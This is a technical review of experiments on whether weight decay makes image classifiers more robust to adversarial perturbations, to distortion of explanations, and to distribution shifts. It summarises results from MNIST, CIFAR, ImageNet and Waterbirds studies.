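In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest L2 perturbation that would make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class. They found barely visible perturbations for every image and every network they tried. These networks included three linear classifiers on MNIST that differed only in the weight decay coefficient.

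| Decay coefficient | Clean test error | Average smallest perturbation, per pixel | The same as an L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |

Weight decay made adversarial examples harder to produce but did not eliminate them. Raising the coefficient from 0.0001 to 0.01 increased the necessary perturbation by about 60% and lowered accuracy by two percentage points. At a coefficient of 1, the necessary perturbation was more than twice as large as at 0.0001, but the classifier misclassified one clean digit in five. Masking can't explain these differences, because a linear classifier's loss is convex in the input, which makes the search exact.

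Szegedy and colleagues did not vary decay in the same way for networks with hidden layers. Their two main example networks used the same very weak decay, and the perturbations needed to cause misclassification were 0.058 and 0.065 per pixel, about the same as for the least regularised linear classifier.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested weight decay even less thoroughly. They state that generic regularisation does not make networks much less vulnerable, but their examples are dropout, pretraining and model averaging. The only decay they tried was an L1 penalty on the first layer of a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums. With a coefficient of 0.0025, training stalled at over 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients allowed training to succeed but "conferred no regularization benefit".

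They did not report how the networks with the L1 penalty performed under attack, though they did for other methods. The ordinary maxout network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits, two networks trained with random pixel noise misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%, and an ensemble of twelve networks misclassified 91.1%. The paper is good evidence against noise and ensembles as defences, but it hardly tests weight decay. Galloway and colleagues complain that later papers nevertheless repeated the early conclusion and did not consider weight decay further.

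### Threes against sevens

In 2018, Galloway and colleagues returned to the logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues had used to separate handwritten 3s from 7s. They applied the same one-step attack with an L-infinity limit of 0.25. In some runs they used what they call expert initialisation, setting the starting weights to the difference between the average 3 and the average 7.

| Starting weights | Penalty | Clean error | Error under attack |
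|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of Goodfellow and colleagues | None reported | 1.6% | 99% |
| Difference of averages, before any training | None | 5.2% | About 60% |
| Difference of averages, 10,000 steps | L2, 0.05 | 4% | 59% |
| Random, 50,000 steps | L2, 3.25 | About 4% | 64% |
| Random, 50,000 steps | L1, 3.25 | About 4% | 43% |

Before training begins, the starting weights already account for 39 of the 40 points in the headline fall in attacked error from 99% to 59%. Training with decay then lowered both clean and attacked error by about one point. It could hardly have done more, because at the learning rate used, 0.00001, Adam moves a weight by roughly 0.1 at most in 10,000 steps.

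The random start is the better test of weight decay because the starting weights do not aid robustness. With it, a strong L2 penalty reduced error under attack to 64%, 35 points below the baseline, and raised clean error by 2.4 points. The baseline comes from another paper, but the model that Galloway and colleagues trained without a defence was also vulnerable to this attack. The gain must come from a better direction of the weight vector, because the one-step attack is exact for logistic regression and rescaling the weights cannot change its success rate.

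Galloway and colleagues note that pixels near the edge of the image are almost always blank. A model can give these pixels small random weights without doing worse on clean images. But if 400 such pixels have weights of size 0.01, an attacker who changes each pixel by 0.25 can move the score by 400 × 0.01 × 0.25 = 1. Weight decay removes these weights because they do little to reduce the training loss.

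It is unclear how many of the remaining errors a better classifier could avoid. Galloway and colleagues found some of the attacked images ambiguous even to a person, because the average 3 is visible in pictures of a 7 and vice versa. But Goodfellow and colleagues say that people can easily read digits with perturbations of this size.

Robustness to one attack is also weak evidence of robustness to another. An L1 penalty of 32 cut error under the first attack to 25%, and adversarial training cut it to about 29%. But both methods concentrated the weights on a few pixels, and an attacker who set a small number of those pixels to full brightness could reduce the classifier's accuracy to chance. The model without a defence resisted this second attack but not the first. The model with expert initialisation and L2 decay was reasonably robust to both.

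### Small networks with hidden layers

*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) describes a similar comparison for LeNet, a small convolutional network, on all ten digits. Fooling the network took larger L2 perturbations when it was trained with a decay coefficient of 0.1 than with 0.0001, and the perturbations looked more meaningful to a person. The paper concludes that high decay helps "at least in simple setups" but is "not the panacea".

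Galloway and colleagues also trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with and without an L2 penalty of 0.001. The network had about 185,000 weights and no batch normalisation. They switched both versions to adversarial training after the first 50 of 250 passes through the data, so the comparison shows only what weight decay adds to adversarial training.

Under 20 steps of PGD, the version with decay was usually 3 to 6 percentage points more accurate for L-infinity limits below 16/255. The largest gain was 6.8 points, at 5/255. Above 16/255 the version without decay did better, but accuracy there had fallen to about 15%.

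They then compared the network with decay to the much larger adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, using two attacks that limit the number of changed pixel values. When the first attack swapped 26% of the values at random, the small network had 63.1% accuracy and the large one 31.7%. The second, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, uses gradients to choose which values to set to their maximum. When it could change up to 1% of the values, it succeeded in 26.9% of attempts on the small network and 28.4% on the large one. The large network was more accurate when every pixel could change by up to 8/255, the usual limit. Since the two networks differ in size, depth and training, none of these gaps measures the effect of weight decay.

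Galloway and colleagues raised PGD's perturbation limit until accuracy fell to chance, which makes complete gradient masking unlikely. But PGD used only the cross-entropy loss, and random swaps do not search for the worst change. A stronger attack could still change the gap of a few points between the two small networks.

Experiments by Liu, Cui and Chan on layer rescaling showed that larger CIFAR-10 networks remain highly vulnerable to adversarial perturbation when trained with ordinary amounts of weight decay. There are no matching figures for networks trained without decay, so the experiments do not show whether decay helped.

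### Weight decay in place of batch normalisation

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, tested weight decay without adversarial training. They first tested earlier researchers' claim that a network's vulnerability grows roughly in proportion to √d, where d is the number of inputs. They enlarged MNIST images by copying pixels, which adds inputs but no information, and trained a linear classifier on each size.

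The experiment again used the exact one-step attack, with a limit of 0.1. Pixel values had been rescaled to unit variance, so this is a smaller change than 0.1 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy under attack was 53.9% at the original width of 28 pixels. The table gives the paper's ratios as percentages.

| Image width | Attacked accuracy, no decay | Decay coefficient | Attacked accuracy with decay |
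|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 18% | 0.01 | 53% |
| 84 | 5% | 0.0225 | 52% |
| 112 | 5% | 0.05 | 54% |

Weight decay removed almost all of the effect of image size, and clean accuracy fell by little more than 1% even at the largest width. Galloway and colleagues attribute this to how the loss scales, since larger inputs produce larger scores unless the weights shrink.

The random starting weights probably contribute as well. When four pixels are copies of one another, their weights always receive the same gradient, so training without weight decay never changes the differences between those weights. These differences do not affect the output on clean images, but an attacker can exploit them by changing each copy separately. If the starting weights have a typical size of 1/√d, their absolute values add up to about √d, which matches the predicted growth in vulnerability. Weight decay shrinks the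 differences at every step. With the experiment's learning rate of 0.01 and 50 passes in batches of 128, a decay coefficient of 0.01 reduces them by about 90%.

They then trained networks with two hidden layers, with or without batch normalisation on one of those layers. They reused the decay coefficients from the linear experiment without further tuning. The attack took 100 small gradient steps within the same limit.

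| Image width | Batch normalisation | Decay | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | No | No | 98.2% | 53.2% |
| 56 | No | Yes | 97.6% | 87.9% |
| 56 | Yes | No | 98.2% | 8.6% |
| 56 | Yes | Yes | 96.2% | 66.2% |
| 84 | No | No | 98.3% | 47.6% |
| 84 | No | Yes | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| 84 | Yes | No | 98.3% | 6.1% |
| 84 | Yes | Yes | 93.3% | 65.1% |

This is the clearest evidence that weight decay can make a network with hidden layers more robust. At a width of 56, decay raised accuracy under attack by 35 percentage points without batch normalisation and by 58 with it. The second gain is consistent with the argument that the size of a normalised layer's weights does not affect its output, because only one of the three weight matrices was followed by normalisation and decay could still constrain the other two.

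The weight decay was strong. By the usual formula, a coefficient of 0.01 and 60,000 training images imply a prior standard deviation of 0.04, compared with 0.18 for the common coefficient of 0.0005. The decay lowered clean accuracy slightly in networks without batch normalisation, but by five points in the wider network with batch normalisation, which is a lot for MNIST.

On larger data sets, the study compared networks with and without batch normalisation but did not vary weight decay. Under a PGD attack, an eight-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10 had 52.9% accuracy without batch normalisation and 35.7% with it. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.03 on a range of about 4, or roughly 2/255, which is much milder than the usual limit of 8/255. For pretrained VGG networks on ImageNet, batch normalisation lowered top-5 accuracy under attack by 8.5 to 11 percentage points, where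 top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest scores.

To check for masking on ImageNet, Galloway and colleagues computed perturbations on one network and applied them to another. Networks without batch normalisation were again more robust, so masking does not explain the difference. But they did not run this check for weight decay, and they say their tests are "not intended as a formal security evaluation".

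For networks with normalisation throughout, the reported benefit of decay is much smaller. *New Interpretations of Normalization Methods in Deep Learning* (2020) compares several normalisation methods on CIFAR-10 in a study of adversarial vulnerability, and reports that decay increased accuracy "a bit". The paper attributes this to smaller weights, which amplify an attack less. This explanation is doubtful because the size of the weights before a normalisation layer does not affect the output. A change in the effective learning rate is a more likely cause.

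### Weight norms under different training algorithms

The choice of training algorithm also affects the size of the weights, even without decay. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, trained the same networks on seven image data sets with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Adam and the related RMSProp. They turned weight decay off, so the study is evidence about weight size, not about decay itself.

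Clean accuracy was similar for all three algorithms, but the SGD networks were consistently more robust. Ma and colleagues measured robustness by averaging accuracy under random noise, L2 attacks and L-infinity attacks. They also bounded each network's Lipschitz constant by multiplying the constants of its layers. Four of the seven data sets illustrate the pattern.

| Data set | Lipschitz bound, SGD | Lipschitz bound, Adam | Robustness score, SGD | Robustness score, Adam |
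|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.80 | 5.75 | 78.0% | 65.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26.8 | 28.7 | 63.2% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 55.7% | 45.3% |
| SVHN | 22.7 | 30.5 | 69.1% | 65.6% |

SGD had the lowest bound and the highest robustness on every data set, but how much the bound differed between algorithms does not predict how much robustness differed. With Adam, the bound on CIFAR-100 was only 4% higher than with SGD, and the robustness score was more than ten points lower. On SVHN, Adam's bound was 34% higher, but its score was only 3.5 points lower. Between Adam and RMSProp, the network with the lower bound was more robust on five of the seven data sets. Ma and colleagues also compare the bounds without dividing them by the margins, although robustness depends on the ratio. The bound may therefore reflect some other effect of the training algorithm that causes the difference in robustness.

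They propose such an effect themselves. Natural images contain little high-frequency detail, so the training data hardly constrain how a network responds to it. When they added noise to test images in one frequency band at a time, low-frequency noise harmed all the networks about equally. On CIFAR-100, noise in some of the higher bands harmed the Adam and RMSProp networks far more.

A linear regression shows how this can happen. If a weight vector w fits the data perfectly, an L2 perturbation of size ε can change the output by at most ε‖w‖, so the expected loss under the worst perturbation is

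$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

In their example, two frequencies occur in the data, with correct weights of 5 and 10, and a third never occurs. Gradient descent leaves the third weight at its starting value of 0.02 because the gradient for that weight is always zero. They model Adam with an algorithm that uses only the sign of each gradient. Because this algorithm operates on pixel values, where the frequencies mix, it also changes the third weight. Its loss under attack was 14.6% higher than that of gradient descent, which implies a third weight of about 4.3.

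Weight decay should help here, since shrinking the third weight doesn't worsen the fit to the data. But Ma and colleagues warn that a penalty on the norm also biases the useful weights. In their example the inputs vary little, with variances of 0.01 and 0.0025, so an L2 penalty with λ = 0.0005 would lower the two useful weights to 4.76 and 8.33. They did not test whether weight decay closes the gap between Adam and SGD in real networks.

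This study uses Croce and Hein's attacks, which are the most reliable of those discussed here. Ma and colleagues also report consistent results for vision transformers, a newer type of image network, and for a set of audio recordings. The two CIFAR-10 networks that Newhouse and colleagues attacked in 2025 fit the same pattern, but they too differed in training algorithm.

### Whether decay makes explanations more stable

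An attacker may want to change the apparent reason for a model's decision without changing the decision. A lender, for example, could hide that a credit model relies on a forbidden characteristic. Many explanation methods produce a map of how much each pixel contributed to the winning class's score. The simplest map is the gradient of that score with respect to the input. Earlier researchers had shown that tiny perturbations can turn such a map into almost any chosen picture while the scores stay nearly the same.

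The gradient changes quickly where the score is strongly curved. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore bound the curvature. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the input. For a fully connected network with L layers whose activation function has first and second derivatives of at most s₁ and s₂ in size, they prove that

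$$\lVert H\rVert_F\le s_2\sum_{m=1}^{L}s_1^{\,L+m-2}\prod_{l=1}^{m}\lVert W_l\rVert_F^2\prod_{l=m+1}^{L}\lVert W_l\rVert_F .$$

Smaller weights lower the curvature bound faster than they lower the slope bound. In a three-layer network, halving all the weights divides the slope bound by 8 and every term of the curvature bound by at least 16.

As with the Lipschitz constant, part of this reduction is only a change of scale. In a ReLU network without bias terms, halving every weight multiplies every value in the gradient map by the same factor, so the map looks the same and is just as easy to distort. Dombrowski and colleagues mostly avoid this problem in their experiments by measuring the correlation between the maps before and after a perturbation, which does not depend on scale.

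Researchers trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, with a smoother activation function and with a direct penalty on curvature. The explanations of these networks' predictions changed less under perturbation than those of an ordinary network. The gain was largest when the researchers combined the methods, so weight decay accounts for only part of it.

Their main test added random Gaussian noise, at levels that barely affected the scores. Gradient masking can't distort the result, because the test uses no gradient-based search, but random noise is a much weaker threat than a perturbation designed to produce a false explanation. All their networks shared one architecture and reached at most 88% accuracy on clean inputs, so these experiments don't show whether the benefit carries over to larger networks.

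## Experiments on weight decay within adversarial training

Adversarial training perturbs the training images before each update, so minimizing the loss pushes the network towards stable scores near those images. Weight decay is no longer needed for this, but it still affects how well the stability carries over to images outside the training set.

### Robust on the training set, vulnerable on the test set

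With an L2 penalty, adversarial training looks for the weights that solve

$$\min_w\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;w),y_i\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

In adversarial training, the inner maximum is the worst perturbation of each image, which PGD approximates. In *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared adversarial training with ordinary training for VGG-19, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They used PGD attacks with an L-infinity limit of 8/255.

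| Accuracy of VGG-19 | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, training images | 100% | 100% |
| Clean, test images | 89.55% | 73.66% |
| Under attack, training images | 0% | 99.98% |
| Under attack, test images | 0% | 41.08% |

The adversarially trained network correctly classifies almost every attacked training image but misclassifies more than half of the attacked test images. Weight decay might reduce this gap of 59 percentage points.

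The Bayesian reading of weight decay is less exact under adversarial training. Suppose a two-class network's probability for "cat" ranges from 0.70 to 0.95 as an image moves within the attack limit. The worst-case probability of the correct label is then 0.70 if the label is cat and 0.05 if it is dog. These add up to 0.75, but the probabilities in a likelihood must add up to 1 across the labels. The Gaussian prior is unchanged, but the solution is therefore a MAP estimate only by analogy.

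### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that continuing adversarial training for too long can lower robust accuracy on test images, whereas in ordinary training more passes through the data rarely hurt test accuracy. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes and first cut the learning rate halfway through. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after that cut and fell to 48.6% by the end, although robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. They named the effect robust overfitting and found it on every data set they tried.

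| Data set | L-infinity limit | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not reflect this overfitting, rising from 86.1% to 86.6% over the same period. Wider networks were more robust but also overfitted.

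The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training, and kept the version of the network that scored highest. For ResNet-18, a smaller residual network, this version had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, close to the 53.3% of the best version chosen using the test set. With early stopping, plain adversarial training also performed as well as TRADES, a later method that balances clean accuracy against robustness and had seemed clearly better.

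They then tried L2 coefficients from 0.0005 to 5 to see whether a stronger penalty could replace early stopping, but none matched it. With the best coefficient, ResNet-18 finished training with a robust accuracy of 44.8% according to the main text, or 48.6% according to an appendix table, both well below the 53.1% from early stopping. The paper is also inconsistent about whether that coefficient was 0.005 or 0.05. The largest coefficients removed the gap between training and test accuracy, but only because the network also fitted the training images badly.

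This result is not evidence against weight decay, because the sweep included no run with less than the usual amount. Its smallest coefficient, 0.0005, was already the default in the paper's other CIFAR-10 experiments, so the sweep tested only whether increasing weight decay prevents robust overfitting.

More data worked better than a stronger penalty. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, and ResNet-18 reached 59.8% with early stopping. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) used an extra set of the same size, and robust overfitting disappeared.

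### A small change in the coefficient

Pang and colleagues tested the range below 0.0005. Of the 21 published methods they reviewed for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, four used a coefficient of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. They trained networks with each value under otherwise identical settings, with 110 passes through CIFAR-10 and an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The networks were ResNet-18 and the much larger WRN-34-10, a wide residual network with 34 layers. They also reported results for WRN-34-20, which is twice as wide.

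| Network | Decay coefficient | Clean accuracy | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0001 | 86.21% | 49.74% | 47.58% |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0002 | 86.73% | 51.39% | 49.03% |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | 86.97% | 57.57% | 53.26% |

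For WRN-34-10, the lowest coefficient reduced robust accuracy by 7.15 percentage points under PGD, which is the source of the paper's figure of more than 7%, and by 5.76 points under AutoAttack, the stronger test. Clean accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points, so tuning the coefficient on clean images would have given almost no reason to prefer the most robust network.

Each figure is for the version of the network with the best PGD accuracy, so the gain is in addition to any from early stopping. Networks with weaker decay learned faster at first but began to overfit sooner. To check whether timing explained the difference, Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate earlier, before overfitting set in, and 0.0005 still gave the most robust network. They also plotted cross-sections of the input space around individual images. The decision boundary lay further from the image with the higher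 coefficient, as expected from the margin argument for weight decay, though a few cross-sections can't show that this holds generally.

The two studies suggest that weight decay helps up to about 0.0005 and adds little beyond that. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, the best ResNet-18 checkpoint reached 53.6% with a tuned penalty and 53.3% with the default.

How much weight decay helps also depends on the training method. Raising the coefficient from 0.0002 to 0.0005 improved TRADES's accuracy under AutoAttack by 2 to 4 points, enough to overtake the best models then on the AutoAttack leaderboard. The same change added only 1.1 and 1.4 points with two faster methods that make 15 and 24 passes through the data. These gains may be smaller because shorter training leaves less time to overfit.

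Even on CIFAR-10, the best coefficient depends on the activation function. With some functions, including tanh, 0.0005 made ResNet-18 much worse, so Pang and colleagues used 0.00005 for those. Their comparison of training algorithms also needs careful interpretation. AdamW reached 42.39% accuracy under AutoAttack and stochastic gradient descent reached 48.51%, but AdamW ran at a learning rate of 0.0001. If it kept the default coefficient of 0.0005, decay removed at most 0.2% of each weight over the whole run, so AdamW trained with almost no decay.

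### Adaptive weight decay

A fixed coefficient has to suit every stage of training. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, argue that it can't. If the gradient of the cross-entropy dominates, the weights grow and the network overfits; if the penalty dominates, the network cannot fit the data. Their method keeps the two in a constant ratio by recomputing the coefficient at every step t:

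$$\lambda_t=\lambda_{\text{awd}}\,\frac{\lVert\nabla L(w_t)\rVert}{\lVert w_t\rVert},\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\big(\nabla L(w_t)+\bar\lambda_t w_t\big).$$

Here L is the cross-entropy on perturbed images, without the penalty, and λ̄ₜ is a running average that gives the newest value a weight of 0.9. With λ_awd = 0.022, the decay part of each step is about 2.2% as long as the gradient part. If the weights have length 20, λₜ rises from 0.00055 to 0.0022 when the gradient's length grows from 0.5 to 2.

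No fixed Gaussian prior corresponds to this rule, since the implied prior width changes with the gradient. The rule also does not shift the solution towards zero as a prior would. If each step uses the whole training set and the weights stop changing, the gradient and the decay must cancel, so they have equal length. But the rule makes the decay only 2.2% as long as the gradient, so both must be zero. Training can therefore stop only where the unpenalised loss has zero gradient. With small batches the gradient never quite vanishes, so the decay keeps acting, but it affects the course of training more than it affects which weights count as best.

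Ghiasi and colleagues compared the rule with the best fixed coefficient they found, using early stopping for both. They measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack with an L-infinity limit of 8/255.

| Data set | Robust accuracy, fixed | Robust accuracy, adaptive | Weight norm, fixed | Weight norm, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.19% | 50.03% | 35.6 | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.53% | 27.15% | 51.3 | 13.4 |
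| Tiny-ImageNet | 16.73% | 19.74% | 25.6 | 15.0 |
| SVHN | 44.16% | 47.10% | 102.1 | 5.4 |
| Flowers | 32.35% | 39.22% | 19.9 | 13.9 |

The improvements of 10% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on CIFAR-100 reported in the abstract are relative. In percentage points, the gains are 4.84 and 4.62, although the text gives the CIFAR-100 gain as 5.08. Clean accuracy also rose, by 2.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 points on CIFAR-100.

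Part of the gain depends on how long the networks train. On CIFAR-10, with the fixed coefficient tuned separately for each length of training, the results were:

| Passes through the data | Fixed decay | Adaptive decay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48.0% | 49.5% |
| 100 | 46.6% | 51.2% |
| 200 | 45.7% | 50.0% |
| 300 | 44.5% | 48.8% |

The main comparison uses 200 passes. At 50 passes, adaptive decay's advantage is only 1.5 points, and on CIFAR-100 it is 1.3. Fixed decay can also do considerably better than it does here. Pang and colleagues reached 52.19% with it, using a somewhat deeper network and a coefficient of 0.0005. They cut the learning rate in sudden steps, while Ghiasi and colleagues lowered it gradually. Rice and colleagues had found that gradual schedules give a lower peak in robust accuracy, so adaptive decay may partly compensate for an unfavourable schedule.

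Adaptive decay seems to work by preventing the network from fitting the perturbed training images too closely. Ghiasi and colleagues report the total training loss, including the ordinary penalty. Subtracting that penalty leaves a cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 of about 0.01 with fixed decay and 1.47 with adaptive decay. On CIFAR-10, the values are 0.02 and 0.06. The gain from adaptive decay on CIFAR-10 was larger at the higher attack limit, rising from 0.5 points at 2/255 to 4.9 at 8/255.

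On ImageNet, where their networks underfitted, the method made almost no difference. At a limit of 4/255, ResNet-50 reached 26.71% with the best fixed coefficient and 26.84% with the best adaptive one, while results for neighbouring fixed coefficients differed by up to a percentage point. The best fixed coefficient was 0.000005, far below the 0.00089 that suited CIFAR-10.

### Why robust networks can have larger weights

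Xiao and colleagues compared adversarially trained and ordinary VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each network, they multiplied the Frobenius norms of the layers and divided the product by the fifth percentile of the margins on the training images. The result was consistently larger for the adversarially trained networks, even though the ordinary ones had almost no robustness. This is the opposite of what we would expect if small weights made a network robust.

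A simple case suggests why. Suppose two images of different classes are an L2 distance of 4 apart, and the difference between the two class scores must be at least +1 at one image and at most −1 at the other. A function can meet this with a slope of 2/4 = 0.5. If the same bounds must hold everywhere within 0.5 of each image, the change must happen over a distance of 3, so the slope must be at least 2/3. A robust function with a given margin must therefore be steeper somewhere between the images than an ordinary one needs to be. Xiao and colleagues offer a related hypothesis, that networks with small weights lack the capacity to fit perturbed training images, but they say confirming it would take much larger experiments.

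They also have a theoretical reason to want smaller weights. For a fully connected network with D layers of width at most h, trained on N examples of L2 length at most B, they prove that the gap between robust loss on training and test data is limited by a quantity that grows in proportion to

$$\frac{(B+\epsilon)\,h\sqrt{D\log D}}{\gamma\sqrt N}\ \prod_{l=1}^{D}\lVert W_l\rVert_F ,$$

where γ is the margin and ε an L2 limit. The product of norms is the same one that bounds the Lipschitz constant, and it is just as loose here. For the VGG networks the bound exceeds 10⁹, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. It can suggest which factors matter but not how large the gap will be.

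In their experiments, raising the decay coefficient shrank the weights and narrowed the gap, but it also worsened the fit to the training images. Training failed completely at a coefficient of 0.01, which on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a prior standard deviation of 0.045, compared with 0.2 for the usual coefficient of 0.0005. Even then, the adversarially trained networks had larger weights than ordinary networks trained with the same decay.

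So the size of the weights cannot be used to rank the robustness of networks trained in different ways, and it is an unreliable guide even among networks that all had adversarial training. In the comparison by Ghiasi and colleagues, adaptive decay made the SVHN network's weights 19 times smaller and raised robust accuracy by 2.9 points, while on Flowers it shrank the weights by less than a third and raised robust accuracy by 6.9 points. Their wide residual networks also contain batch normalisation, which cancels the effect of the size of the weights in the layers before it. For those layers, the fivefold reduction on CIFAR-10 would make the effective learning rate 25 times higher at the same nominal rate, and the experiments do not separate that effect from any benefit of small weights themselves.

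### Later robust accuracy and the usual coefficient

Adversarial training still leaves a large gap between robust accuracy on training data and on test data. Xiao and colleagues (2026) put robust accuracy at around 80% on training data and 60% on test data for methods that reduce overfitting. The methods they cite date from 2020 and 2021, so 60% is a rough reference point, not the best result as of 2026. On ImageNet, Rice and colleagues (2020) trained an existing network further, and its best version reached 37.3% robust accuracy with perturbations limited to 4/255, half the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

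The standard weight decay coefficient has changed little. Xiao and colleagues mainly used 0.0005, which they found best for robust accuracy in their setting. Pang and colleagues had recommended the same value for CIFAR-10 six years earlier. At that value, weight decay is one part of a training method that gets most of its robustness from the perturbed training images.

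## Experiments on subgroups, misleading features and new domains

A new background, a new camera or a different mix of subgroups can change inputs much more than an adversarial perturbation, and can also break the relation between a feature and the label. Weight decay can make a network perform worse under these shifts, depending on which features require the smallest weights and how much emphasis training gives to rare examples.

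### Why a smooth function can still fail

A small Lipschitz constant guarantees little when an input moves far. Suppose a new background changes half of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.3 each. The image moves an L2 distance of 0.3 × √1,536 = 11.8, about 24 times the usual attack limit of 0.5. For an image with a margin of 10, the margin argument guarantees the same prediction only if the network's Lipschitz constant is below 0.6.

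A network that flat may be unable to do its task. Two photographs of different animals on the same background can be closer together in input space than two photographs of the same animal on different backgrounds. Making the slope small in every direction therefore can't make a network ignore the background and still tell the animals apart.

A small weight norm protects against some image corruptions much better than others. Adding random noise with standard deviation s to every pixel typically changes a linear score by s times the L2 norm of the weights. Brightening every pixel by c changes the score by c times the sum of the weights. With 784 weights of size 0.05, noise of 0.1 typically changes the score by 0.14. Brightening by 0.1 changes it by 3.9 if all the weights have the same sign, and not at all if half are positive and half negative. The L2 penalty therefore limits the effect of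 noise directly but limits the effect of brightening only loosely, as it does for an L-infinity attack.

### A misleading feature that needs little weight

When a feature predicts the label in the training data but not afterwards, an L2 penalty can increase a model's reliance on it. Take a linear model with two input features and labels y of +1 or −1. The core feature always equals y. The misleading feature equals 5y in 95% of the training examples and −5y in the rest. The model minimises half the average squared error plus (λ/2)‖w‖², which gives the weights

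$$w_{\text{core}}=\frac{4.75+\lambda}{\Delta},\qquad w_{\text{mis}}=\frac{4.5\,\lambda}{\Delta},\qquad \Delta=(1+\lambda)(25+\lambda)-20.25 .$$

The table shows the scores for an example with label +1, where a negative score is an error.

| λ | Core weight | Misleading weight | Score if the features agree | Score if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
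| 1 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.89 | −0.53 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.66 | −0.58 |

Without a penalty, the model ignores the misleading feature. The penalty favors that feature because adding 1 to the score requires a weight of 1 on the core feature but only 0.2 on the misleading one, and the penalty is proportional to the square of the weight, which is 1 for the core feature and 0.04 for the misleading one. Once λ exceeds 0.22, the model misclassifies every example on which the features disagree. These examples make up 5% of the training data but could make up most of the data after a shift.

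The penalised model is also smoother and, on most examples, more robust to small perturbations. At λ = 1, its Lipschitz constant is 0.23 instead of 1, and examples whose features agree are 3.9 from the decision boundary instead of 1. An adversarial test on those examples would show a large improvement.

The harm depends on the feature's scale. If the misleading feature took the values ±1, the core weight would be larger at every λ and the model would make no errors. Giving both weights the same Gaussian prior means assuming that the larger-valued feature typically contributes five times as much to the score. Rescaling the inputs removes this assumption for a linear model, but a deep network computes its own features, and the user cannot directly control their scales.

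### Waterbirds and CelebA under a stronger penalty

Sagawa and colleagues tested strong L2 penalties on photographs with misleading features. They started from a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained it in two ways. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

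$$\min_w\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_i(w)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

Here g is a group, such as waterbirds on land, and n_g is the number of training examples in it. Training therefore requires a group label for every example, though the network doesn't need one at test time. The default λ was 0.0001. The strong penalty used a λ of 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, where the smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

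| Data and λ | Training | Average test accuracy | Worst group, training data | Worst group, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 0.0001 | Ordinary | 97.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| Waterbirds, 0.0001 | Group DRO | 97.4% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, 1.0 | Ordinary | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Waterbirds, 1.0 | Group DRO | 96.6% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| CelebA, 0.0001 | Ordinary | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% |
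| CelebA, 0.0001 | Group DRO | 94.7% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, 0.1 | Ordinary | 95.8% | 40.4% | 37.8% |
| CelebA, 0.1 | Group DRO | 93.5% | 93.4% | 86.7% |

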